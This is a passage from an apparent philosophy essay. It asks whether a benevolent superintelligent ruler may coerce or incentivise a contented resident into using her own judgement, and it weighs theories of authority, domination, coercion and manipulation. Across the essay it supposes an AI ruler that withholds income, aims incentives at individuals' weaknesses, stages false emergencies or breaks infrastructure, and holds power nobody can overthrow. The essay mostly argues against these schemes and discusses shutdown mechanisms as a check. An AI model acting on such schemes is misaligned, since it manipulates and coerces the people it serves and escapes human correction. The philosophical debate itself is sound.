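One passage in Raz suggests a third possibility, that a government may sometimes coerce people over whom it has no authority. Kirby points out that the government could then manage and control these people but could not properly punish them, because they would have broken no law that bound them. On this reading, the ruler could be justified in having Mara carried to the council, but not in telling her that she had done wrong by staying at home.

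Viehoff gives a clearer reason for requiring that people be able to identify an authority. An expert's orders are supposed to make up for the subject's own poor judgement. They can do this only if the subject is better at identifying the expert than at judging the matter directly. A small child manages this by obeying her parents because they are her parents, without knowing why parents deserve to be obeyed. Mara could likewise obey whoever rules. She would do well under a good superintelligence, but she would also obey a bad one and might never notice the difference.

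### Whether using one's own abilities is exempt

Viehoff gives romantic choices as an example of decisions where acting on one's own judgement may matter more than choosing correctly. The ruler could probably find Mara a better husband than she would find for herself. The ruler may suggest this man to her, but under the independence condition it has no authority to order her to marry him.

The ruler might argue that this condition supports its plans. Raz includes it chiefly because autonomy is valuable, and the ruler wants Mara to make more decisions, not fewer. It would order her only to make plans and would leave their content to her. Such an order is coherent. An army instructor can tell a cadet to choose the route and refuse to say which is best, and the cadet obeys by using their own judgement.

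But the cadet has joined the army, while the ruler's order would determine how much of Mara's life she runs herself. Her own decision matters more here than it does about what to have for dinner, because this choice affects all her later ones. Raz also denies that autonomous people must decide everything on its merits. He thinks recognising that someone else would decide better can be a wise use of autonomy. Mara has reached that conclusion about nearly everything, which may well be going too far, but the independence condition would be pointless if it protected only people who decided correctly.

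The ruler's competence also undermines one of its reasons for wanting Mara to practise. Kirby quotes Raz as saying that we value the ability to exercise judgement because of its purpose, which is to get us to act as we have reason to act. A sufficiently reliable ruler would serve that purpose better than Mara's judgement could. She would then need her own judgement mainly in case the ruler failed or she wanted to leave. If her judgement matters instead because using it makes her life her own, then she should also decide whether to use it.

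A ruler that agreed with Hurka could avoid this difficulty, because its reason for ordering her to practise would not depend on results or autonomy. But it would be basing its claim to authority on a theory that she has almost no way to check and that many thoughtful people reject.

The ruler still has plenty of authority under the independence condition. It may set speed limits and quarantine rules, because other people depend on them and getting them right matters much more than letting Mara choose them. It may also require the yearly review of her arrangement, because the review requires her to make the decision herself.

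### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) rejects the inference from knowledge to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means the moral power to give people duties by commanding them. Doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

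Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund proposes instead that political power needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He excludes the views of people who are crazy or vicious, or who simply want to subordinate others, but he thinks a mistaken view can still be qualified. So even if the pope knew God's will directly, it would not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

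A superintelligence might have something like the pope's direct access to the truth about the good life, but Rawls's burdens of judgement would still lead reasonable people to doubt that it did. They would have much less reason to doubt its expertise in medicine or engineering once it had cured their illnesses and kept their bridges standing for fifty years. Estlund's test could therefore allow a superintelligence to run the hospitals, if everyone with a qualified view could accept the arrangement. The test still rules out the authority to make people use their abilities against their wishes, because an excellent record in surgery does not show that a person is wrong to prefer a quiet life.

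Much depends on who counts as qualified. Viehoff notes that critics doubt whether anyone can decide this in a principled way, and Estlund deliberately leaves his list of disqualifications unfinished. The ruler could add laziness to the list and so dismiss Mara's objection. But she is neither crazy nor vicious, and she is not trying to subordinate anyone. Disqualifying her merely because she does not want to be improved would assume what the ruler has to justify.

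Estlund thinks competence matters. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a society could replace elections with coin tosses, which treat everyone equally by giving no one any influence over the result. Jury verdicts have moral force partly because trials tend to get the facts right, although a verdict binds people even when it is wrong. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance. It also has to do better than other procedures that all qualified points of view could accept, but not better than every possible expert. A superintelligence would not be entitled to replace the town assembly just because it made fewer mistakes.

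*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of his argument, maintains that it does not block every form of rule by experts. It offers a more modest reason to doubt such rule, that the available options may depend on who decides. In Mara's town, for example, a superintelligence could choose the best site for a playground, but it could not give the residents a playground whose site they had chosen. A second-best site might be worth more to them because they chose it.

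Estlund's own account of authority may still help the ruler. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that people can come under an authority without consenting to it if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. He calls this normative consent. For example, if a group set up a fair system of jury trials where there had been no courts, it would be wrong to refuse the system's authority, so people would be bound as if they had agreed. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this reasoning would favour whichever procedure was most likely to reach the right decisions, rather than democracy. A superintelligence could then argue that it would be wrong to refuse a ruler that would end famine and wrongful imprisonment.

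That might be a good argument for some of its powers. But refusing a court leaves other people without justice, whereas Mara harms nobody by refusing to let the ruler improve her. Her refusal seems wrong only if she owes it to herself to develop her talents, and then the ruler is again relying on a contested view of the good. Estlund also says that normative consent can justify authority, but not coercion or other invasive acts. So even if Mara had a duty to attend the council, that would not by itself entitle the ruler to drag her there.

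The ruler might reply that it does not need authority. It could admit that Mara has no duty to obey it and arrange things so that she does what it wants. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate authority from coercion when they ask whether experts may choose the values that AI systems follow. One complaint is that some people would gain illegitimate authority over others, and another is that they would illegitimately coerce them. Steingrüber and Baum think the coercion complaint is more promising, but only if an AI's design really can coerce its users. The same is true of Mara's ruler, since it could change her life a great deal without giving her an order.

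### Whether a friendly superintelligence would dominate people

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, defends an old republican idea of freedom, according to which Mara is unfree even if the ruler never interferes with her. He says one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the will of whoever has the power, and nothing forces them to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected.

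A slave whose owner is away is therefore still dominated, even though nobody is interfering with him. People can also face interference without being dominated. *Digital Domination* (2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank you for locking up the drinks cupboard. Similarly, holding Mara to a promise would not dominate her if she had asked the ruler to do it and kept control of the terms. But she controls the terms of her present arrangement only because the ruler lets her.

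*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. Researchers have worried a good deal about how to make such an AI care about human welfare, but Sparrow argues that succeeding at this would not be enough. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that a kind owner's pets are still pets, because they run about the house only as long as the owner allows it.

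Having the AI consult people before acting would not solve the problem either. Sparrow says that a government's power must be "hostage to reason". It has to listen to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if it fails to convince them. As a last resort, they can overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would be free to ignore people even after asking for their views.

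Sparrow considers an AI designed so that it could never want to harm people's interests. This might preserve freedom, Sparrow allows, but he doubts that humans could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests drifted away from their own. Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, whereas people living under a superintelligence would have a strong reason to flatter it.

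Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would apply to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, would know their interests better than they did, and could not be overthrown. If domination is a sufficient reason not to want a superintelligence to exist, it is also a sufficient reason not to want God to exist. Luck finds no difference between the two cases that would block this conclusion.

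Some people would accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for instance, has written that he hopes there is no God. A believer might answer that a creator has a claim on people that a machine they built does not, but Pettit's definition makes no exception for creators. Luck's own solution is to deny that people should want as much freedom as possible. Luck imagines a future in which AI gives people endless luxury, and they become so corrupt and fearful that they plan to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. The AI can never act against human interests, so it lets them destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In a second imagined future, the AI has the power to stop them and does. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity.

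This seems right, and it shows that domination can be worth accepting. But the AI in Luck's example protects the aliens, which Mill would have allowed, and Mara isn't planning to attack anybody. The example supports letting a superintelligence keep enough power to prevent atrocities, but not letting it use that power to decide how Mara spends her week.

Luck's other example is closer to Mara's case. Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing all their unchecked power would destroy the care and intimacy that children need. She wants the least dominating arrangement that still allows for good care. Luck infers only that domination is sometimes permissible, and does not claim that adults are like children. Gheaus's standard is more useful here than the comparison with children. Under it, the ruler could keep only the power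 it needed for some important purpose, and it does not need power over Mara's evenings to keep her neighbours safe.

Sparrow and Luck disagree less about Mara than they first appear to. Luck defends only a dominator that gives people as much freedom as it rightly can, and is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would do so. Sparrow admits there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Neither position implies that a ruler may use its power to make a contented adult more active.

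### Whether more capable people would be freer

Under Pettit's definition, training alone would not end the ruler's domination, because the definition depends on whether people can control the power over them, not on how much they can do. If the town were full of able planners after twenty years of training, but the ruler could still overrule any of them, they would still be dominated. Similarly, wealthy Romans owned slaves who worked as doctors, teachers and accountants, and these skills did not make the slaves free.

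Domination has degrees, however, and greater ability among residents could reduce it somewhat. People who can grow food and mend pumps have less to fear if the ruler threatens to withdraw its help. They may also be quicker to notice a bad decision and better at explaining what is wrong with it. But Pettit says that people must be able to contest decisions more or less effectively, and they cannot do so if the ruler can ignore their objections. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people authorise a government conditionally, as relative equals, and that the condition would lapse under a superintelligence because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement. Better-educated residents might be more willing to resist, but the ruler's judgement would still be far better than theirs.

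Training could even make people more servile. A councillor who knows that the ruler reads every proposal may become very good at guessing what it would like to read. If the ruler forced people to train, it would be using its unchecked power over them more than before, hoping they would mind it less later.

To reduce its domination by much, the ruler would have to give up some of its power permanently, unlike Mill's despot, who merely holds power in reserve. It could give several independent groups the means to shut it down and leave itself no way to take them back. Sparrow doubts that humans could force such limits on a superintelligence, but a willing one could help to build them. The residents would have to take its word that the shutdown mechanism worked until some of them understood it, so at least a few would need to become very capable. Mara would not have to be one of them, and she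 could have a vote on whether the ruler stayed in power without ever using it.

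## Where offers, incentives and withheld help become coercion

A ruler that keeps its power sets the consequences of each of Mara's choices. It can pay her to plan her own week, charge her if she doesn't, or withdraw its help until she does. To tell which of these methods would force her and which would only encourage her, we need an account of coercion, and philosophers disagree about the right one.

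### Threats, offers and baselines

Modern discussion of the subject begins with Robert Nozick's article *Coercion* (1969). In the simplified version of his definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it. The other person believes the announcement and holds back, at least partly to avoid the consequence. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, says that the vast majority of later theories follow Nozick in treating coercion as using threats to pressure someone's will.

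Under this definition, if Mara hears the announcement and stays on the sofa, the ruler has only tried to coerce her. Carrying her to the council would not be coercion either, because it bypasses her will. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats such physical force as a separate type of coercion.

Offers can have the same form as threats. "Your money or your life" might come from a robber, or from a drug company that sells the only cure for a disease. The robber makes people who refuse worse off than they would otherwise have been, while the company leaves them as ill as they already were. Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the baseline. On the standard view, refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than the baseline, refusing an offer does not, and only threats coerce.

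Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean predicted or morally required. He imagines an owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the usual morning, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

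Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, credits Harry Frankfurt with an objection to judging threats by what people expect. A shopkeeper who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but has not threatened them if they can shop elsewhere. In such cases it makes more sense to ask what people could have done if they had never received the proposal.

### A hundred units a week

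Suppose the ruler gives everyone 100 units of income a week and adds 20 for those who run their own affairs. Under a second scheme, it gives everyone 80 and adds 20 on the same condition. Mara forgoes 20 units by declining under either scheme, so the incentive is the same size. But declining leaves her with 100 under the first scheme and 80 under the second, and whether 80 is a loss depends on the baseline it is compared with.

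If Mara expected 100 because everyone received 100 last year, the ruler is threatening to cut her income with the 80-plus-20 scheme, but if nobody has ever had more than 80, it is offering her a rise. The moral baseline depends instead on what the ruler owes its subjects. If it owes each of them 100, it is threatening to withhold 20 units that are rightfully Mara's, even if it has never paid them before, but if it owes her only 80, it is making an offer. Identical rules and incomes could therefore put Mara under threat in one town and not in another.

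If history and justice support different figures, Nozick's rule lets Mara use the higher one. She would like 200 even more, but her preferences alone cannot set the baseline. Michael Gorr has proposed that the recipient's preferences should always set it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on that view, an employer who threatened to fire a worker for shirking would be making a coercive threat, because the worker would prefer to be paid for doing nothing.

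The question of what would have happened without the proposer has more than one answer. If there were no superintelligence, Mara might have to work hard for 60 units a week. Both schemes leave her better off than that, so the ruler could attach almost any condition to them and still call them offers. But if the ruler had never thought of the condition, it would probably have given her 100, since withholding 20 saves it nothing. Zimmerman finds a similar ambiguity in wage bargaining. If one employer in a competitive market withdrew an offer, the worker would get the same terms from another. If every employer did, we would have to imagine a different economy before we could say whether the worker was better or worse off.

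The moral baseline seems the best guide to whether the ruler wrongs Mara, but Zimmerman argues that it is a poor guide to whether she is free. If a scheme coerces people only when it violates their rights, we must decide what justice requires before we can ask whether the scheme is coercive, and answering that second question adds little. People who share Zimmerman's view also point to legitimate threats. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". This threat seems coercive even if the officer is in the right.

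In Alan Wertheimer's influential theory, a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, the 80-plus-20 scheme is a threat if Mara has a right to 100, but it does not coerce her as long as she can live comfortably on 80. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thinks several baselines are useful and the choice among them depends on what is at issue. In Mara's case, the issues include whether the ruler has given her what it owes her and whether she can afford to refuse.

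### When the basic share falls

Suppose the bonus stays at 20 while the basic share falls, and that decent food, heating and medicine cost 25 units a week. Suppose also that Mara dislikes running her own affairs so much that an income is worth only half as much to her if she has to run them to get it.

| Basic share | Income with the bonus | What that income is worth to Mara | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
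| 100 | 120 | 60 | Declines |
| 80 | 100 | 50 | Declines |
| 22 | 42 | 21 | Declines |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | Complies |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | Complies |

The gap is always 20 units, but the pressure on Mara varies greatly. At 80, if she declines, she misses a few luxuries. At 10, she can keep running her own affairs only by going cold or hungry. At zero, even people who comply cannot live decently, so they would have to agree to almost anything else the ruler proposed.

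In the row for 22 units, Mara declines and goes without something she needs. By Nozick's definition nobody has coerced her, because she did not give in. Other theorists, including Grant Lamond, think coercion is something the coercer does, whether or not it succeeds. Their view fits this case better, because a ruler that puts severe pressure on its subjects should still be open to criticism when one of them is stubborn enough to refuse.

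Zimmerman expresses the role of pressure in a formula. Where A is what the coercer wants done, T is the threatened consequence and u stands for how good an outcome is for the victim, a proposal coerces only if

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

Here n is the threshold at which pressure becomes coercive. A robber who demands money or a life easily passes it, but someone who says "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not. Zimmerman cannot say exactly where the threshold lies. He is unsure, for example, about a person who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer. The table's figures can't settle it either, because they measure income, and five units matter much more to someone who has ten than to someone who has a hundred.

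Moked (2009) argues in *Perfectionism, Economic (Dis)incentives, and Political Coercion* that a proposal coerces only if it presses hard enough to remove the alternative as a genuine option. Moked is answering Jeremy Waldron, who compares taxes on disapproved activities to robbery because both artificially make an option worse. The robber threatens to kill people who keep their money, and the tax makes the activity more expensive. Moked replies that this threshold lets us avoid the dispute about baselines. A one-dollar tax on a ten-dollar activity falls below the threshold. A subsidy does not become coercive merely because the state has police and prisons, since nobody has to visit a subsidised museum.

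Moked's argument implies that the 100-plus-20 and 80-plus-20 schemes are not coercive, but that a basic share of 10 is. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the milder schemes are just. If Mara has a right to 100, the ruler wrongs her by paying her 80, just as a petty thief wrongs someone who can easily afford the loss.

Moked also allows that a polite request can work as a threat when it comes from someone powerful. An employee may have reason to fear a boss who has not threatened anything and does not mean to. Mara gets everything she has from the ruler, so even "I would be glad to see you at the council" could frighten her. Anderson's own theory explains this fear, because it locates coercion in the power that some agents have to enforce their decisions on others, as a police officer can on a citizen. Mara knows that the ruler has this power even when it is being friendly. To keep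 its invitation from working as a threat, the ruler would have to convince her that she would lose nothing by declining.

### A ruler that sets its own baseline

Some philosophers believe that offers can coerce too. In Joel Feinberg's example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child only if she has sex with him. He did not cause the illness, and he gives her an option she would otherwise lack. Feinberg still considers the offer coercive, because she has no acceptable way to refuse.

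Zimmerman thinks an offer is coercive only if the person making it actively prevents the other from having something better. He imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island, and offers him a terrible job there. Another factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, also offers him a terrible job there. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute may be mostly verbal, since the kidnapping, rather than the job offer, seems to be coercive.

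The distinction matters for Mara's ruler. Zimmerman requires that the better alternative be feasible, and he lets a proposer's costs count against its feasibility if the proposer is merely failing to help. A baker may refuse to give bread away because flour and labour cost money. A ruler that supplies everything at almost no cost lacks this excuse, because it could always give Mara the larger income.

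It is less clear whether the ruler actively prevents Mara from having it. Zimmerman compares someone who buys up all the penicillin in the world with someone who happens to own the only supply left after an accident. If both charge outrageous prices, he is inclined to say that the first coerces the sick and the second only exploits them. A superintelligence that merely produced things better than anyone else would resemble the second owner, while one that controlled all the land and energy and stopped anyone from setting up a rival supply would resemble the first. If Mara's neighbour has 120 units and wants to give her 20, a ruler that forbids the gift is actively preventing her from having a better life.

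The ruler can also change what people expect. Zimmerman discusses Daniel Lyons's example of a dictator who abolishes all civil rights and then returns them one at a time to subjects who perform disagreeable tasks. Each returned right leaves a subject better off than the day before. The ruler could do the same with income by cutting everyone's share to 80, waiting a few years until that seemed normal, and then announcing a bonus of 20. If the baseline is what people expect, waiting turns the threat into an offer. Zimmerman avoids this result by pointing out that the dictator took away the better situation.

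A ruler that had been in charge from the start could set incomes at 80 on the first day without taking anything away, and nobody would have an earlier income to compare that with. We would then have to ask what the ruler owed people. In a human economy, the answer depends partly on costs, but here the 20 units withheld from Mara go to nobody. If the ruler could just as easily give everyone 120, it is hard to see why her rightful share should be only 100. If her share is 120, even the 100-plus-20 scheme keeps part of it from her.

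The ruler might answer that nobody has a right to everything that others could give them for free. A private owner could reasonably say this, since they may want to keep things for personal use. But a benevolent ruler holds these resources for its subjects' benefit and does not need them itself, so its only reason for withholding 20 units is to get Mara to exert herself. If that reason is good enough, the ruler owes her 80 units and is making an offer; otherwise it owes her more and is making a threat. We therefore cannot use the moral baseline to decide whether the ruler may pressure her, because we have to settle that before we know what the baseline is.

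The ruler's motive also makes withheld help look more like a penalty. For Lamond, coercion is pressure that comes from an intention to set back someone's interests in order to change what they do. A baker who refuses bread to people who can't pay does so to cover costs, not to make them feel hungry. But the ruler withholds the 20 units because Mara will notice that she doesn't have them.

But the kind of help the ruler withholds matters. If it stops planning Mara's week, she has to plan it herself or leave it unplanned, and planning is the skill she is meant to practise. If it withholds her heart medicine until she plans her week, it is using an urgent need to control something unrelated. Kiener describes a view on which such an improper connection can make a proposal illegitimate even if the proposer would be entitled to carry out the threat. For instance, someone may be entitled to report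 another person's crimes to the police, but not to use that threat to make them join a clinical trial. A ruler that wanted Mara to practise planning could stop arranging her evenings, but it should keep supplying her medicine and make sure she ate if she forgot to order food.

### Chan's restraint and Conly's use of force

Joseph Chan's moderate perfectionism would allow the ruler to promote practical judgement, but only by gentle means. According to Mang, Chan distinguishes agency goods, virtues or dispositions such as practical wisdom and courage, from prudential goods such as friendship and the enjoyment of art. Chan thinks that a state may promote both kinds by relying on separate judgements that most people accept, without having to adopt a complete philosophy of life. A supporter of filial piety, for example, should not ask the state to promote it on the grounds that it is central to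 Confucianism. The ruler could argue that the ability to make decisions helps most people in a crisis, without asking them to accept its whole theory of human flourishing.

Mang's *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism* explains that moderate perfectionists do not want to force citizens to live in any particular way. They also want to preserve civility, a concern for the bond between fellow citizens who disagree. In an earlier article, Mang admits that even voluntary programmes are usually indirectly coercive, because they depend on compulsory taxes. A superintelligence that needs no taxes would avoid this problem, so the 100-plus-20 scheme could be freer of coercion than any arts subsidy today.

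But human governments also keep their subsidies modest because money is scarce, whereas the ruler could offer a bonus of 2,000. On the same assumptions as before, Mara would comply, because half of 2,100 is much more than 100. This would not coerce her while she could still live well on 100. Over time, though, people with 2,100 units a week might bid up the price of the few things that even a superintelligence cannot multiply, such as houses beside the lake. Their holidays and dinners might also become too expensive for Mara to join. A large enough reward could therefore make her basic share inadequate without reducing it.

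Mang favours gentle methods partly because he thinks coercion is usually less effective and often backfires. That gives human governments a reason to avoid it, but a superintelligence might coerce people very effectively. Its reason for restraint would then have to be civility or Raz's concern with independence.

Sarah Conly, by contrast, defends some uses of force. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people make predictable mistakes, such as discounting the future and assuming that bad luck happens to others, that keep them from getting what they want. She thinks governments should sometimes take a harmful choice away, for example by banning cigarettes, because warnings and nudges leave many people free to go on hurting themselves. She doesn't consider this insulting, because she thinks it reflects an accurate view of human judgement. But the law must serve people's own long-term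 aims, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and no more efficient method may be available.

A superintelligence could meet the last three conditions more often than any parliament, so Conly's argument would give it a great deal of power over some people. It might justify compelling a man who has wanted for years to take charge of his life but keeps putting it off. But Conly defends paternalism about means and rejects perfectionism. Mara's life serves her own aims, so forcing her to change it would fail the first condition. Chan would let the ruler encourage her to change, but not force her. A ruler that wanted to compel Mara would have to combine Chan's willingness to promote contested goods with Conly's willingness to use force, which neither recommends.

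### Whether changing the payoffs manipulates people

Waldron's further objection applies even to mild incentives. He says, in a passage quoted by Steven Wall in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that intentionally "messing with the options that one faces" can be manipulative, and that it insults a person by treating them as "incapable of making independent moral decisions on the merits of the case". If council meetings are worth attending, Mara should be able to go because of what happens at them, but if the ruler pays her 20 units, she may go for the money and never consider whether they are worthwhile.

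Moked answers that incentives don't have to deceive anyone, because people can know that an activity is cheap only because of a subsidy. Money can also make it easier to choose an activity on its merits. Moked's example is a composer who must choose between concert music and advertising jingles, which pay extremely well. A grant for serious music would let the composer give more weight to the value of the work. Other people might try a subsidised activity because it is cheap and then come to like it for itself.

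The composer needs the grant because the market already favours jingles. In Mara's town, only lack of interest keeps people away from the council, so paying them to attend does not offset any other financial pressure. Prices there also carry less information. The price of bread in an ordinary shop depends partly on wheat and wages, but if idleness costs Mara 20 units, that figure reflects only the ruler's opinion of idleness. If the ruler says so openly, she need not be misled, but she will still be responding to its opinion rather than to a fact about the world.

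Moked recognises a second form of manipulation, exploiting someone's weaknesses. An incentive might be irresistible to one person because of a quirk of character, or so tempting that anyone would find it hard to refuse. Human subsidies are usually too crude to exploit individual quirks, but a superintelligence would know those of every subject. If Mara adored a certain cellist, it could offer her a private concert by that cellist on the night after each council meeting. Moked's remedy for bad motives is to set incentives high enough to affect people who are eager or indifferent, but not high enough to move those who are firmly opposed. The 100-plus-20 scheme does this, since Mara turns it down. A ruler that set each person's incentive just above the point where that person would give in would move even the firmly opposed.

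Jonathan Quong also regards perfectionist subsidies as manipulative, as Billingham (2017) explains in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*. Quong takes from Nozick the idea that A manipulates B by deliberately changing B's situation to produce a choice that B would not otherwise have made, when B would have preferred the original situation. The state taxes people to fund subsidies that make some activities cheaper, but most citizens would rather keep the money and spend it as they like. For example, the state might take 20 of someone's 100 units and return them only for approved activities.

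Billingham defends Raz by replying that Quong assumes people were entitled to the money taken in tax. If the tax pays for good options that people would otherwise lack, it takes only what taxpayers already owed under Raz's duty to support one another's autonomy. This is a good answer for a human government, but the ruler cannot use it to justify keeping 20 units from Mara. The ruler can provide everyone with good options at no cost, so those 20 units do not pay for anyone else's opportunities.

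George Sher argues that every government shapes preferences and incentives anyway, which is a more general reply to the charge of manipulation. If he is right, the ruler does not reduce Mara's autonomy any further merely by shaping hers on purpose. Wall adds that a state could even help people judge for themselves by counteracting pressures that cloud their thinking.

Mara's ruler certainly cannot stay out of the matter. However, Sher's conclusion holds only if the intended effects are no stronger than the unintended ones they replace. Under a human government, the pressures on people come from many decisions made by different officials for unrelated reasons. A new road may suit commuters while a tax rule suits people who stay at home, so a person who wants an unusual life can often find some arrangement that happens to help. One agent that foresees and chooses every effect can make them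 all push in the same direction, and Mara would then face much more pressure than a human government produces by accident.

The fact that some influence is unavoidable also doesn't make any particular influence acceptable. A supermarket has to put the sweets somewhere, but that does not excuse putting them where one particular child will be unable to resist. Sher's reply shows that we can't require the ruler to leave everyone's incentives alone, since the ruler cannot do so, but it does not justify aiming those incentives at Mara. The ruler could make both a quiet life and a busy one easy to begin and easy to leave. This would not be perfectly even, but people's choices would depend much more on what they thought of the two lives.

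### Marks of coercive perfectionism

Because the ruler can set the baseline, we need practical signs that it has moved from encouraging people to coercive perfectionism, which means using threats or force to make them live in ways the ruler considers better.

The most important sign of coercion is that people cannot live tolerably without complying. By this test, a basic share of 80 units is enough and a share of 10 is not, whatever the ruler owes them. The share must also cover taking part in ordinary social life, or a growing bonus could leave people who don't work unable to join their neighbours for dinner. It has to be secure too, because Mara may comply out of fear if she knows that the ruler may cut her share next year. The ruler should therefore guarantee the basic share in advance and raise it as the cost of an ordinary life rises.

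People also need a real way out. Feinberg describes a coercer as someone who makes it impossible to both refuse the demand and escape the penalty. The ruler leaves that possibility open if Mara may accept gifts from friends, farm land or move to a town with different terms. But someone in her condition must be able to use these exits. After twenty years of complete service, she could not live off a field and a bag of seed, so the ruler would have to help her leave even though it disapproved of where she was going.

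Secrecy about an incentive's purpose is another warning sign of coercion. Mara should know that the 20 units are meant to make her more active, how the ruler chose the amount, and whether her neighbours receive the same offer. She could then discount the bonus when deciding whether the council was worth her time, and complain if the ruler had designed it around her weaknesses. Openness alone is not enough, because robbers usually state their demands openly and still coerce their victims.

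Finally, there should be many ways to comply. If only council service earns the bonus, the ruler is paying people to live one kind of life. Mara has more freedom if she can also earn it by looking after a friend, learning the cello or planning a journey, and she is more likely to find something she would want to continue without payment. The ruler should also let her propose activities it hasn't thought of, such as listening closely to music.

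Some of these signs matter more than others. A ruler that gave Mara 10 units a week would be coercing her even if it explained its reasons fully and paid the bonus for any of a thousand activities, because she would still need the bonus to eat. If it guaranteed her 100 units and paid the bonus only to councillors, it would have a narrow idea of the good life, but she could turn the bonus down.

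## Creating hardship and difficulty on purpose

A guaranteed income does not protect Mara from a flood. A ruler that wants her to use her abilities could leave her income alone and instead cause floods, burst pipes or food shortages for her to deal with. Raz's Hounded Woman, who spends every waking moment escaping a beast, shows what is wrong with danger that takes over a life. Most troubles are smaller and rarer than hers, and a ruler can cause them in several ways, some much easier to defend than others.

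### Floods, pumps and false alarms

Suppose the river beside Mara's town floods every few springs. If the ruler could hold back the water but lets the flood come because filling sandbags makes people organise themselves, it leaves a natural hardship in place. If it breaks the town pump so that the residents must work out how to mend it, it creates a real hardship. If it announces that the wells will be dry in two days while it keeps a full tank behind the hill, it stages a false one. If it sets aside a valley with no services, where anyone may go to farm and dig wells and may come home whenever they like, it offers voluntary difficulty.

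Among humans, failing to stop a flood is usually less bad than causing one, partly because stopping it takes effort and somebody else might have done it. A ruler that could stop the flood without effort has neither excuse. If it also wants the flood to come, its purpose is the same as if it had caused the flood. A natural flood is still better in some ways, because nobody aimed it at Mara, and she can find out how often it comes and choose a house on the hill. But suppose the ruler dammed the river years ago, let people build cellars along the bank, and then removed the dam to make them more active. What counts as natural then depends on the ruler's earlier decisions, as the baseline for Mara's income does.

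Breaking the pump on purpose also makes the repair less useful for training the residents' judgement. Someone who mends an ordinary pump learns about pumps, but once people know that the ruler breaks things to improve the residents, they will try to work out what answer it has in mind. They may also just ask it to stop.

### Difficulty people choose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours voluntary difficulty. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Mara already lives in something close to it. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview about the book, Bostrom compares the needs that shape ordinary lives to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He wonders whether people without such needs would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

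One of Bostrom's remedies is artificial purpose, in which people set themselves an arbitrary goal that includes a limit on how they may reach it. A golfer, for example, aims to get a ball into eighteen holes using a club, though carrying it there by hand would be easier. In a world with superintelligent helpers, a person could likewise decide to build a boat without asking the AI to build it, and would then have to do the work. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, describes artificial purpose as tasks and challenges that AI designs for people. A ruler could do this very well, since it could fit each task to a person's abilities as a good teacher does.

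Either way, the ruler can only offer Mara an artificial purpose, and can't use it to make her exercise her abilities if she declines. Golf, for example, would be difficult for her only if she adopted its goal, and she would rather not play.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a variation for people who want their efforts to matter to somebody. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, using technology to guarantee the sadness if necessary, so that the climber has someone to save. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. Two willing people can make such a pledge as a game, but it would be much worse if the ruler, without asking Mara, arranged for her oldest friend to be miserable until she joined the council. That would be closer to taking a hostage, because Mara would face a real need and have no decent way to refuse.

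Alexander also doubts that sport would survive accurate forecasts. If a computer could tell weightlifters exactly what they would lift after two years of perfect training, a competition would mostly show who had missed the fewest sessions. The ruler can probably make such forecasts about everyone in the valley, so it would have to keep them to itself, and the people there might reasonably ask it not to make them.

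Some people will want the danger to be real. Alexander discusses Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without the usual rescuers, where a climber who falls into a crevasse may die. He asks what should happen if the dying climber shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. He thinks climbers might agree on a safe word beforehand, but he is unsure whether the law should allow zones without one.

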